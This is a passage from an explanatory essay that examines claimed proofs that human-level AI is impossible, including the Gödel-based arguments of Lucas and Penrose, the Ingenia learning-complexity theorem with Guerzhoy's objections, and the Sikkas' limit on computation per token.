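Other well-known impossibility claims failed in different ways. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have shown that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. He allowed that a new discovery might change this, but none was needed. The Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to a pair of wings at about the time his article was attracting attention.

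The physicist Ernest Rutherford made fun of people who expected to use the energy inside atoms. He had the known facts right. But according to Clarke, in a chapter that a blog reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Rutherford overlooked the possibility of a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Uranium fission turned out to be such a reaction, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago in 1942, five years after his death.

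Clarke attributed mistakes like Newcomb's to a failure of nerve, because the relevant facts were available, and mistakes like Rutherford's to a failure of imagination, because they weren't. A careful critic could have caught Newcomb's and Bickerton's mistakes at the time. Checking Rutherford's facts would not have exposed his, although someone might have asked how he knew that no such reaction existed.

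### Clarke's first law and the claims nobody remembers

Clarke derived what he called his first law from cases like these: a distinguished but elderly scientist (in physics, one over thirty) is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call something impossible. People often quote this humorous law against those who doubt that machines will match us, but it is poor evidence that the doubters are wrong.

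Clarke collected failures, so his examples don't show how often claims of impossibility are right. Suppose that scientists have made a thousand firm claims of impossibility, and that 950 of them were right. A chapter about famous blunders will take all its examples from the other fifty, and its readers will conclude that such claims are nearly always wrong. Correct claims are easily forgotten because nothing happens afterward. No book tells the story of a patent examiner who rightly rejected a perpetual motion machine. Even Clarke relied on claims like that examiner's when he contrasted Edison's light bulb, which experts had wrongly ridiculed, with a "wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion".

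The real proportion is unknown, and the selection also works in the other direction. Some false claims of impossibility have probably survived because they discouraged everyone from trying. The list of blunders shows only that eminent people can be completely confident and wrong, so their eminence doesn't settle the matter.

The astronomer Richard Woolley came close to saying this in 1936, in an unkind review of an early book on rockets. The book's author had reminded readers that experts once thought flight impossible, and Woolley answered that "an analogy such as this may be misleading". He was right about the analogy, because the Wright brothers' success is no evidence that rockets can reach space, but the "difficulties of so fundamental a nature" that he saw in rockets were not fundamental.

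### What an adequate case must contain

These cases suggest what to ask of any argument that human-level AI is impossible, whether or not it contains a theorem.

1. The claim stays the same from beginning to end. The author says which machines, which ability, what level and what kind of obstacle, and the conclusion covers nothing that the argument left out. Wantzel's theorem passes this test, but "nobody can trisect an angle" does not.
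2. The author states the bridging premise and supports it with evidence from outside the theorem. It is not enough that the premise looks natural or that the mathematics needs it. Von Neumann's rule about averages looked natural to physicists for decades.
3. The argument covers every way of getting the result, including ways that nobody has thought of. The conservation of energy does this for perpetual motion. Bickerton considered a single way, and it wasn't the one that rocket builders had in mind. An author who can't cover them all should say which remain open.
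4. The argument doesn't also rule out something known to exist, a fault known as proving too much.
5. The conclusion is no more certain than the weakest premise. If the argument needs the conjecture that P does not equal NP, or a particular theory of how the brain works, then "impossible" means "impossible if that is true".
6. The author says what evidence would count against the argument. This matters most in an informal case, where it is easy to explain away each new machine as not really doing the thing in question.
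7. Competent people who would like the argument to fail have tried to break it, and the author has answered them. Wide acceptance is not a substitute, as the thirty years between Hermann and Bell show.

A theorem guarantees that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Proving one also forces the author to write down at least some of the premises, which is why Hermann could identify the faulty one in von Neumann's theorem. An informal case doesn't guarantee that its conclusion follows, but it can still be stronger than a theorem if its premises are better tested. Most people would trust the conservation of energy, for example, more than the premises of von Neumann's theorem.

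It would be unfair to demand certainty because, as Fetzer argued, no one can be certain about physical things. A critic who rejects an impossibility claim because some doubt remains would also have to reject the claim that perpetual motion is impossible.

### Who bears the burden of proof

People disagree about who has the burden of proof. One view puts it on whoever says human-level AI is impossible. That claim covers every machine anyone will ever build, and watching machines fail could never establish it, so its supporters need to give a reason. Sceptics can answer that whoever says a thing can exist should produce it. They can point out that the lack of a proof that no herb could cure every disease doesn't give hospitals a reason to plan for one.

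Neither side has proved its claim. Those who say that human-level AI is possible also owe an argument, and they have no proof either. Physicalism gives a good informal reason to expect that some artefact could do what the brain does, but extending this to computers depends on the unproved premise that they can simulate any finite physical system. A machine that everyone agreed was human-level would settle the matter, but the people who say that one already exists have not persuaded the rest. Until somebody produces a proof or such a machine, the question is open, and the lack of an impossibility proof does not show that human-level AI is possible.

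Decisions about safety can't wait until we know whether human-level AI is possible. In such decisions, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to go without a precaution, and it gets heavier as the possible harm grows. An engineer, for example, has to show that a bridge will hold. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, without waiting for someone to prove that it would. But if every danger that nobody had disproved called for expensive precautions, there would be no end to them, so people who want precautions need some positive reason, though not a proof, to take the danger seriously.

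Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, instead put the burden of proof on those who thought a weapon was possible. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city was "impossible for many years". In the extracts Arsov gives, his reason is that, as far as he knew, nobody in the world knew how to build one. He said he wished the American public would leave such weapons out of their thinking. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, less than twelve years later.

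## Checking a proof from logic: Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that machines can't match minds starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas set out the argument thirty years later, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Guerzhoy notes that people now use the argument against language models too. Nobody in this debate doubts the theorem, so the argument's success depends on whether the step from formal systems to minds is valid.

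### How Gödel built an unprovable sentence

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all stated exactly enough for a computer to check any proof. The standard system for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms such as x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the number after y. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other.

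Gödel's first incompleteness theorem established that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic is complete. To prove it, Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. If we use these codes as powers of successive prime numbers, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90, and we can recover the formula by factorising 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in much the same way. Checking whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another is then a long but routine calculation, which can be expressed in the system's own language.

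The next step is to construct a sentence about itself. If a formula has a blank, x, we can fill the blank with the formula's own number. The result is the formula's diagonal sentence. Now let U(x) be the formula "the diagonal sentence of formula number x has no proof", and let u be the number of U. The diagonal sentence of U is U(u), which means that the diagonal sentence of formula number u has no proof. But formula number u is U, and its diagonal sentence is U(u), so U(u) means that U(u) itself has no proof. U(u) is the system's Gödel sentence, called G.

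If G had a proof, the system could verify it and so prove that G has one. That would prove G's negation, but a consistent system can't prove both G and its negation. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof, and since that is what G means, G is true. As Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that G's negation has no proof either, but Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

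Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The system can carry out the reasoning in the last paragraph, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G is true". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which a consistent system of this kind can't do.

### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in five steps.

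1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms, and the arithmetical truths that the machine can produce would be the theorems of that formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
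4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, and so is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone describes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas was right that the problem remains if we add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, because that makes a new machine, which has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever has one that it never reaches, because a finite rule generates the whole list and Gödel's method applies to that rule too.

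Turing had raised a different objection in 1950. He granted that any given machine must fail on some question, but people make mistakes too, and we can feel superior only to "the one machine over which we have scored our petty triumph". Another machine might answer the same question correctly. Lucas replied that he didn't have to beat every machine at once. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which machine, and Lucas then needs to find only one thing he can do that the machine can't. This is a good answer to Turing, but it works only if Lucas can always take the third step.

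### Knowing that a system is consistent

To see that the Gödel sentence is true, a person has to know that the machine's system is consistent. If the system describes that person, he must be consistent himself. He must also be able to recognise the system as a description of himself, or at least establish its consistency when shown it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out the problem of consistency to Lucas before the 1961 paper came out, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. The person outdoes the machine only if he also knows that the system is consistent.

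Most mathematicians are sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence. But this gives them no advantage over machines in general, since standard set theory is also a formal system and contains a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Adding one axiom to Peano arithmetic can make it much harder to know whether the system is consistent. One such axiom is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the enlarged system is consistent (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that the ordinary axioms are true). If it is false, some even number is a counterexample. Checking every pair of smaller primes proves this within ordinary arithmetic, so the enlarged system contradicts itself. Its Gödel sentence is therefore true exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is. When Lucas wrote, nobody knew whether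 the conjecture was true, so nobody could see whether this Gödel sentence was true either.

A system that described a human mathematician would be far more complicated. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people might never understand it well enough to use Gödel's method on it. On his view, Lucas's argument shows at most that either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or people can't comprehend the axioms of any system that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him construct the Gödel sentence. They could, because constructing it from a full list of the rules is routine. But they would also have to show that the rules never lead to a contradiction, and Lucas gives no reason to think they could.

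Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies "are mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that people give up a contradiction when they notice it, while an inconsistent machine would assert anything. That is true of a machine that draws every consequence from its axioms. But a program, like a person, can hold two contradictory statements for years without combining them. Lucas himself mentions the informal theory of sets, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

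His other answer was that a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it in order to think at all. The assumption may be necessary for thinking, but it could still be false.

C. Whiteley parodied Lucas's argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Anyone else can assert it consistently, but Lucas contradicts himself if he does. So if one thinker can't assert a sentence that others can, that isn't evidence that the thinker is a machine or that the others have special insight.

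### Penrose's first argument

Penrose's 1989 argument was close to Lucas's but used Turing's theorem about halting. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, granted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but thought that Gödel's gave him something more. By 1994 Penrose concluded more cautiously that mathematicians don't discover truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it produces only truths.

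The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that conclusion, but points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that our reasoning may still follow a sound algorithm, even if we can't tell that it is sound. Introspection doesn't reveal which algorithm we follow. Brain scans might, but that knowledge would come from outside the algorithm, and Gödel's theorem limits only what a system can prove from its own axioms and rules.

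Penrose tried to rule out this possibility as well. He argued that if a formal system F captured our reasoning, we could see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since we would hardly reason by rules we found dubious. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can prove that some set of axioms and rules gives the same answers, but those rules may be as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could check them just by looking.

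In his reply, Penrose (1996) called such an algorithm far-fetched but not "an entirely illogical possibility". It would have to settle questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, an ability that was no help to our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand, which extends to advanced mathematics. But if evolution could produce a general ability that also works for advanced mathematics, it isn't clear why that ability couldn't be computational. Either way, his reply concerns only what is plausible, so his first argument doesn't prove that minds aren't machines.

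### "Suppose I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most critics missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. In this argument, "I am F" means that F captures every method of proof available in principle to a human mathematician.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". F′ is sound too, because the extra axiom is true.
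3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But I have just worked out that the sentence is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ has exactly those resources, so it ought to be able to prove the sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers found none of the obvious flaws in this argument. He thought that, strictly, it shows only that I can't know I am F, but that even this would threaten AI. Penrose answered that it is enough to suppose that I am F, without supposing that I know it.

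Chalmers eventually traced the contradiction to the second step, which assumes that I know my own methods to be sound. He developed an idea of Daryl McCullough's to show that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose a reasoner knows arithmetic, notices what she believes, draws simple inferences and is completely certain that she never believes a contradiction. Gödel's diagonal method gives a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not believe H". She can reason that if she believed H, she would notice, and so believe that she believed it. She would also believe that she didn't, because H is equivalent to that. This would be a contradiction, and she is certain that she never believes one, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But that conclusion is equivalent to H, so she has proved H and now believes it, which leads her to the same contradiction.

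This reasoning doesn't assume that she is a computer. A non-computational mind that was certain of its own soundness would reach the same contradiction, so the contradiction doesn't show that she isn't a computer.

Penrose answered by restricting what the reasoner may assert. Suppose she asserts all the true statements of the form "this program never halts", and nothing else. She can then trust herself without contradiction, because H is not a statement of that form. This is a fair reply to the claim that trusting oneself is always inconsistent, but it's doubtful that his own argument survives the restriction. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, and that its premises are then inconsistent. The usual restrictions on truth either make the reasoning invalid or bring in further presuppositions. *Penrose’s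 New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) constructed a system in which "true" and "provable" can apply to statements that contain those same words, as Penrose's argument requires, and proved that the argument is invalid in that system. These results concern particular ways of making the argument precise, so they don't rule out every repair, but they show that Penrose's version is not a proof.

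### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem. He argued that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human mathematician could ever settle them by any method.

Suppose that everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove is true, and that some machine produces exactly the same statements. The machine's system is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true and the machine never produces it. The mathematician therefore can't prove the sentence either. He also can't prove its negation, which is false, so the sentence is absolutely unsolvable. Unlike Lucas's argument, this one doesn't require the mathematician to know which machine matches him or that its system is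 consistent.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he could prove it. Koellner sets out explicit principles about truth and about what an idealised human mind can prove, and shows that Gödel's "either ... or" conclusion follows from them. He also reports results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showing that these principles are not enough to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. The principles seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, so Koellner concludes that no argument of their kind can succeed. In the system he constructed for Penrose's second argument, nobody can prove or refute either half of Gödel's conclusion.

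The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed Penrose's second book in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* and found several technical mistakes. Penrose accepted them but insisted, apparently correctly, that they didn't affect his main argument. By Penrose's account, Feferman also mentioned a cautious reading of Gödel, on which the mind could be a computer if absolutely unsolvable problems exist. Penrose conceded that, put this way, a sound algorithm behind human mathematics seemed possible, but he still thought his second argument ruled it out.

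### What the argument would show about performance

Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would not show that human-level AI is impossible. He accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and called the question it could not answer "niggling, even trivial". A machine that could not prove one very long sentence about its own rules could still diagnose patients and write contracts. It could also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which allows a system to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation.

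The mathematician in these arguments is also an idealisation, with unlimited time and no lapses of attention. Real people produce a finite amount in a lifetime, and D. Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a machine could be programmed to produce all of it. Lucas replied that the relevant question is what a living person could still go on to do. That may be the right test of whether a person is a machine, but a machine only has to do a person's work to replace her in a job.

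Lucas left open the possibility that people could build a mind. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of "valves and relays" might become unpredictable and answer the Gödel question correctly, but said that it would then no longer count as a machine. On that definition, no machine could ever be a counterexample to his conclusion, but the definition would not make such a system any safer.

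Penrose's view has more practical content, because he thinks that mathematical understanding in general is not computational. If he is right, we would expect computers to fall short on much more than a single Gödel sentence. But this is a prediction, and the results AI systems achieve in research mathematics test it better than Gödel's theorem does.

### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth announced another proof that AGI is impossible, based on what he called the infinite choice barrier. He defined AGI as an algorithm that can perform all cognitive tasks at or above human level. His theorem is about a program π that gives an answer to every problem x in an infinite set X. Φ(x) is the best possible answer, and the loss measures how far the program's answer is from it. He claims that for any error ε > 0 there is a problem x with

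Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε.

In words, every program does badly on at least one problem. He assumes that no algorithm can list all the members of X, and that the loss is "semantically non-trivial", a term he doesn't define precisely.

Schlereth's key step uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs compute, such as always returning the square of the input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Schlereth applies this to the property of staying within ε of the best answer on every problem in X, and infers that no program has it.

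That doesn't follow. No algorithm can identify every program that squares its input, but a beginner can write one in a line. Rice's theorem also applies only to properties that at least one program has, so by using it, Schlereth assumes that the kind of program he calls impossible exists.

The theorem is also false as stated. Let X be the set of all programs that never halt, each written as a number. No algorithm can list this set. Let the problem be to double a given member of X, and let the loss be the distance from the right answer. A program that doubles its input still has zero loss on every member of X.

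Someone could repair the theorem by choosing problems whose answers are uncomputable, such as whether a given program halts. Turing proved that every program gets some case of this problem wrong. But people don't get every case right either, so nobody meets the standard of giving the best answer to every problem. That standard is much higher than the human level in Schlereth's definition. He says that people decide problems that computers can't, but admits that people may be wrong. A computer can also make a guess that may be wrong. The repaired theorem would rule out an infallible machine, but it wouldn't rule out a machine that is as good as people.

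Schlereth adds that a program with a fixed set of symbols can never form a new concept, and gives Einstein's idea of relative time as an example. But Einstein explained that idea in ordinary German and mathematical notation. New concepts can come from new combinations of old symbols, and a computer can combine its symbols in unlimited ways. Schlereth also claims that learning is impossible where extreme events are so common that the average is infinite. But such quantities still have a median, which a learner can estimate from examples, and people who deal with extreme events have no better data.

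Schlereth's proof fails as mathematics, so the question of a bridging premise doesn't arise. Lucas and Penrose start from a true theorem, but their argument fails at the bridging premise because it requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent or sound, whatever system describes it. Defending their argument requires explaining how people could know this, without assuming from the start that people are not machines. Gödel's conclusion doesn't depend on such knowledge and still holds, but it leaves open whether the mind is a machine.

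## Checking a proof from computational complexity: learning from data

Lucas and Penrose argue that a computer could not do everything a mind does. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so a program for it exists. The paper argues that nobody could find such a program in a practical amount of time by learning from examples of human behaviour. It calls this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who attempts the task under ideal conditions.

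### The AI-by-Learning problem

Ingenia has examples of what people do in various situations, with no errors or irrelevant details, and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour is a string of some fixed length. The examples come from a distribution called D, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in situation s. The task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, of length at most K, for which

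Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation drawn at random from D. In words, the program has to pick something a person might do slightly more often than a blind guess would.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The margin ε(n) only has to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed power d once n is large. If situations are 100 digits long and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to be right 25.01% of the time. The learning method may even fail on most attempts, as long as it succeeds with non-negligible probability δ(n). The theorem also holds if A itself runs quickly, so the difficulty is in finding the program, not running it.

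### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

To prove that a problem is hard, computer scientists usually show that a quick solution to it would also solve another problem they already know to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a size k and a supply of examples, each pairing a string of n digits with a label, 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of these is true:

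- Some fast program of size at most k gives the right label every time.
- No program of size at most k, fast or slow, is right more than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> of the time, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If n is 10,000 and c is a half, the extra term is 1/2<sup>100</sup>, which is too small to notice. The solver has to say which case it is. This can be hard even though perfection and chance are so far apart, because labels that follow a complicated rule can look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. The Ingenia theorem therefore depends on the widely held but unproved belief that NP-hard problems have no quick solution, even by methods that use random choices and are occasionally wrong.

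The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a quick learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on these examples to get a program.
4. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
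6. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably have found one that beats chance. If none exists, no program of that size can beat chance by a noticeable margin. The answer is therefore right with high probability.
7. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so M does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one substantial part of it, such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys", which will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve. They argue that building a mind piece by piece won't work either, because quick ways of making the pieces and joining them would add up to a quick way of making the whole. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like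 has not tested it critically enough. That inference would be reasonable if the theorem applied to real machines, but otherwise it only makes their claim harder to refute by observation.

### The two meanings of D

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step of the proof. His later paper on language model scepticism cites the 2024 paper as accepted in 2026 by *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

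When the paper introduces AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the second step, D is whatever distribution comes from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which needn't have anything to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on other data, so assuming that M can learn from human examples doesn't justify expecting it to work on arbitrary strings.

The authors could say that M must work on any distribution, and their appendix does require it to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work with that definition. But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning any rule that a fast program can follow, and its name is misleading. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some such rules are unlearnable. The proof establishes that for every quick learning method there is some distribution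 on which it fails, but the authors need to show that every quick method fails on the human distribution.

Likewise, a problem can be hard in general while a single case of it is easy. Choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total is NP-hard, but if the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each number double the one before, anyone can find the selection by writing the total in binary. For a total of 13, the selection is 8 + 4 + 1. So we can't tell whether a particular list is difficult just from knowing that the general problem is NP-hard.

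Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can already learn. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by content. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" leaves the mathematics unchanged, because the proof requires only that a fast program can generate examples from D. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify ImageNet, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy concludes that either the formal definition misses what "intractable" ought to mean, the proof is flawed, or someone got astonishingly lucky with ImageNet. To address the last possibility, he gives the easier task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that no feasible method can learn this task either.

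A defender might answer that ImageNet is a fixed task, while the theorem is about what happens as situations get more complex. This is a fair point about ImageNet, since results of this kind don't establish how large n must be before a problem becomes unmanageable. But it doesn't apply to the brightness rule, which stays easy to learn however many pixels the pictures have.

### How the authors have responded

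D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate the examples. By Guerzhoy's account, both the original paper and van Rooij have implied that this restriction matters. He replies that it is too weak to distinguish human behaviour from other things a fast program can generate, such as strings that no person would ever write, or labels from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

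Van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists, without discussing the objection. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They also rely partly on the theorem to argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, because generating theories of the mind would be intractable too.

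A footnote in the preprint comes closest to an answer. In it, Van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say that the theorem excludes only domain-general prediction, across all kinds of subject. That would explain why ImageNet was possible. But the proof has no premise about domains, and its definition of D doesn't separate narrow tasks from general ones, so they can't use it to rule out the general ones while allowing the narrow ones. They would need a further argument that generality makes human behaviour as hard to learn as the worst distributions, and neither paper gives one.

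### What structure does for a learner

A numerical example shows how much the distribution matters. Suppose a hidden rule turns the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of answers. If the rule could be anything, a learner that has seen 500,000 different patterns can answer those correctly but has to guess the rest, so it is right about 74% of the time overall. To be right 99% of the time, it must see 98% of the patterns, which is more than a million.

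Now suppose the rule is a linear threshold function, which works like a doctor's checklist. Each "yes" answer adds or subtracts points, and the result is "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. The learner doesn't know the points or the threshold. With 20 questions, there are at most 2<sup>400</sup> such rules, far fewer than the 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible without the restriction.

A bad rule, one that is wrong on more than 1% of patterns, has at most a 99% chance of agreeing with any one random example. Its chance of agreeing with all of m examples is at most 0.99<sup>m</sup>. The chance that any bad rule at all survives is therefore at most

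2<sup>400</sup> × 0.99<sup>m</sup>,

which is below 2% when m is 28,000. So if the learner picks any threshold rule that fits 28,000 random examples, it will almost certainly be right at least 99% of the time on new ones. Standard methods can find such a rule quickly, and in practice far fewer examples are usually enough.

The gap widens as the problem grows. With 40 yes-or-no questions, learning an arbitrary rule takes about a trillion examples, while the same calculation gives about 111,000 for a threshold rule. Both kinds of rule turn the answers into a single yes or no, but only the threshold rule is learnable.

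The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the hopeless half of this example. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists two, one for learning from labelled examples and one for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Under the learning theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible rule. For every rule that fits the examples and gives "yes" for a new case, there is another that gives "no" for that case and agrees with the first everywhere else. Any guess, whether it comes from a sophisticated neural network or a coin toss, is therefore right for half of these rules.

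This would be a problem for AI if the rules that occur in the world were drawn at random from all the possible ones. They aren't, and a method can do well if its assumptions, which researchers call an inductive bias, suit the rules that do occur. The learner in the example assumed a threshold rule, which worked well, but it would have done badly if the right answer had been "yes" whenever the number of yeses was odd. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns all over a picture, and Guerzhoy reports that researchers believe this is why they are easy to train on photographs.

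Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. The no-free-lunch theorems don't show whether that structure is enough to make human behaviour learnable. People may never find a suitable inductive bias for learning it, but nobody has proved that they won't.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

A repaired proof would have to be about human behaviour, and Guerzhoy sees several obstacles. One is that the original paper describes the distribution of human behaviour only in words, and mathematicians can't prove anything about it until someone defines it precisely. Someone might try to show that the distribution is "almost" arbitrary, so that the hard cases still come up. Guerzhoy says such a proof would be very interesting, but nobody has produced one.

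A more promising idea is that people can follow algorithms. If a person can work out a cryptographic hash with pencil and paper, human behaviour includes data that no feasible method could learn from inputs and outputs alone. But if the examples include the person's written working, the task may become much easier. The examples may also include computer code for the algorithm, in which case the learner only has to run it.

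Leaving out the working can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. In a one-time pad, for example, a person encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message. Without seeing the key, no machine or other person can predict the encrypted message, so failing at this doesn't put a machine below the human level.

Even a repaired proof wouldn't rule out every way of building human-level AI. AI-by-Learning requires a program to imitate what people do, but human-level AI only has to do their work at least as well. A chess program could fail to imitate people because it found a winning move that no person would consider. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. A theorem about learning from human examples wouldn't apply to a machine that learned this way, or to one whose designers used other knowledge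 about how to solve the problem.

The authors describe their result as a reliable lower bound on how hard the real task is, because Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. Better data does make the task easier, but they also made it harder by requiring the method to cope with any distribution. They haven't shown which change matters more, so the lower bound doesn't follow. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with the authors that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

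### Sikka and Sikka's limit on each step

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka of Stanford University and his father Vishal, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, make a narrower claim, that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity. Unlike the Ingenia theorem, their argument is about how much computation a finished model does, however it was trained.

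A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of d numbers. To produce the next token, it compares the tokens it has so far with one another. With N tokens there are about N² pairs, and each comparison takes about d multiplications, so the amount of computation is

O(N² · d),

which means that it grows no faster than N² times d. It doesn't depend on how hard the question is. On the Sikkas' computer, a small version of Meta's Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or set a problem in algebra.

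That figure doesn't come from the formula. This model uses lists of 3,072 numbers, so N² · d is less than a million. Nearly all the computation is in other operations, which the Sikkas leave out because they assume prompts are long. But they are right that the computation for each token is limited, and a model that has to answer a hard question in a single token may not have enough.

In their theorem, the Sikkas claim that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task. For their proof, they cite a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less. The 1965 theorem is true, but it doesn't imply that every task covered by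 the Sikkas' theorem needs more time than the model has.

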